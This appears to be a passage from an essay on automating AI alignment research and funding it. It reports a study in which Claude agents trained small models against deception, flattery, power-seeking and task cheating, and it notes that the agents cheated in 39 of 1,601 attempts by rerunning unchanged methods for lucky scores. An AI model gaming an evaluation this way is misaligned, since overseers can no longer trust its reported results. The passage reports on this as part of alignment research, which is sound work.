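Carlsmith is fairly optimistic about automating empirical alignment research, because people have a good record of evaluating ordinary science. He proposes doing large amounts of this automated research to find better ways of checking conceptual work. He also thinks companies have strong commercial reasons to solve many of the same evaluation problems, since they want AI to do other kinds of science. That is an argument for independent funders to spend their money on other problems. He warns that people could have capable AI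 researchers and still run out of time.

Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, tested number-go-up research, which aims to raise a measured score. For each of ten failings, such as deception and flattery, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 read the literature, proposed training methods and tried them on a small model, with access to each other's results. Each trial used about half an hour of training on one processor, and a run lasted up to 48 hours. A method's score was the fraction it closed of the gap between the original model and a perfect one.

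The share of the gap that the best method closed ranged from 26 per cent for flattery to 96 per cent for cheating on the task. For all ten failings, the best method also improved results on a test the agents had never seen. The gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger.

The methods had to pass a check that they hadn't damaged the model's general abilities, but the check was loose. It would usually detect only a drop of more than about 11 to 13 points in instruction-following scores. Those scores fell with all ten methods, and by 9.5 to 12 points with five of them.

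Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 people who had worked on AI safety for an average of two and a half years. Each person had up to eight hours to develop an idea. The ideas covered seven of the failings, and on all seven the agents' best method beat the best human idea, after 6.4 hours on average. On deception, the agents closed 85 per cent of the gap and the humans closed 20 per cent, according to Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures*.

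Chen and colleagues warn that this isn't a direct comparison, because the humans couldn't test and improve their ideas. The agents' figure is also the best of roughly 150 noisy scores. If 150 equally good methods had random errors with a standard deviation of three points, the top one would score about eight points too high. And researchers at the leading companies might have had better ideas. The experiment does show that agents can search cheaply. They cost about $4 an hour to run, not counting the processors, while Chen and colleagues paid the humans $150 an hour.

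In a further test, Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. The early version reached an alignment score of 65 per cent in about 60 hours, compared with 72 per cent for the released model. This is closer to the case that matters, in which a weaker system helps to align a stronger one, but Opus 4.8 is only slightly more capable than Sonnet 5.

Within each problem, the agents tended to settle on the methods the existing literature favoured. On flattery, 98 per cent of their methods trained the model on its own answers after removing the flattery, and on power-seeking, 95 per cent came from one family of methods that teach a model to prefer some answers to others. This may not be a mistake, because the agents sometimes switched to another kind of method when it scored better, and runs with more varied ideas didn't score higher. Sharing results seems to have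 helped, as it did in several of the simulated communities of scientists. In a test on flattery, agents that couldn't read each other's results closed 17.1 per cent of the gap, compared with 23.3 per cent for agents that could, though each figure comes from a single run.

Humans weren't obviously more original than AI agents. An AI judge scored the novelty of the agents' winning methods at 39 for flattery and 42 for power-seeking, compared with 36 and 41 for the human ideas. When Chen and colleagues let agents try only ideas the judge considered new, the scores rose to 64 and 66. In simulated conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour, the new method for power-seeking did much better than the usual one, but the new method for flattery did worse. So a funder can get more varied methods from agents by asking for them, but some will be worse.

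The larger risk is that agents will narrow the range of approaches by making measurable work so much cheaper than the rest. Nobody has a score for MIRI's theory of agency, so agents can't work on improving it. Anthropic researchers concluded in an earlier study that the bottleneck is moving from having ideas to designing good evaluations. Agents that share the same training may also make the same mistakes, so a thousand of their studies could be less varied than they look. Chen and colleagues also caught agents cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly by rerunning an unchanged method in the hope of getting a better score by chance.

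Automation could widen the range of approaches if people used the savings to develop neglected ones far enough to test them. For example, agents could look for a prediction about an existing model that follows from MIRI's theory but not from the companies' assumptions. This would be valuable even if most attempts failed, but somebody would have to choose to fund it, since by default agents will work on problems that already have scores.

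### How money and people are divided

The available counts suggest that most people already work on approaches that researchers can test on current models. The largest such count is Arb Research's estimate of more than 500 full-time staff improving existing models. Interpretability has grown from a handful of researchers to hundreds in about five years, according to Robert Wiblin's interview with Neel Nanda of DeepMind. In September 2025, Stephen McAleese estimated that only about 600 people worked in technical AI safety, with another 500 in policy and other non-technical work. These counts are hard to reconcile because people disagree about which company employees do safety research.

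Funding is harder to trace because companies rarely publish what they spend on alignment. The largest charitable funder, Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), announced in February 2025 that it planned to spend about $40 million on technical safety research over five months, across 21 areas. Much of that money was also for experiments on current models, though the funder invited some theoretical work.

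These figures suggest that a small rival group is cheap to keep, though they don't show how best to divide researchers between approaches, which depends on how much each approach would gain from another person. At $150 an hour, five researchers working 2,000 hours a year cost $1.5 million, excluding computing costs. Moving ten people out of the largest group, which has 500, would shrink it by 2 per cent and could double the size of a ten-person group. The funder could ask the small group to publish predictions about the next generation of models, and gradually reduce its support if the predictions kept failing. A group that expects its theory to apply only to much more capable systems would find it hard to make such predictions, and the funder would have to decide how long to support it on the basis of its arguments alone.
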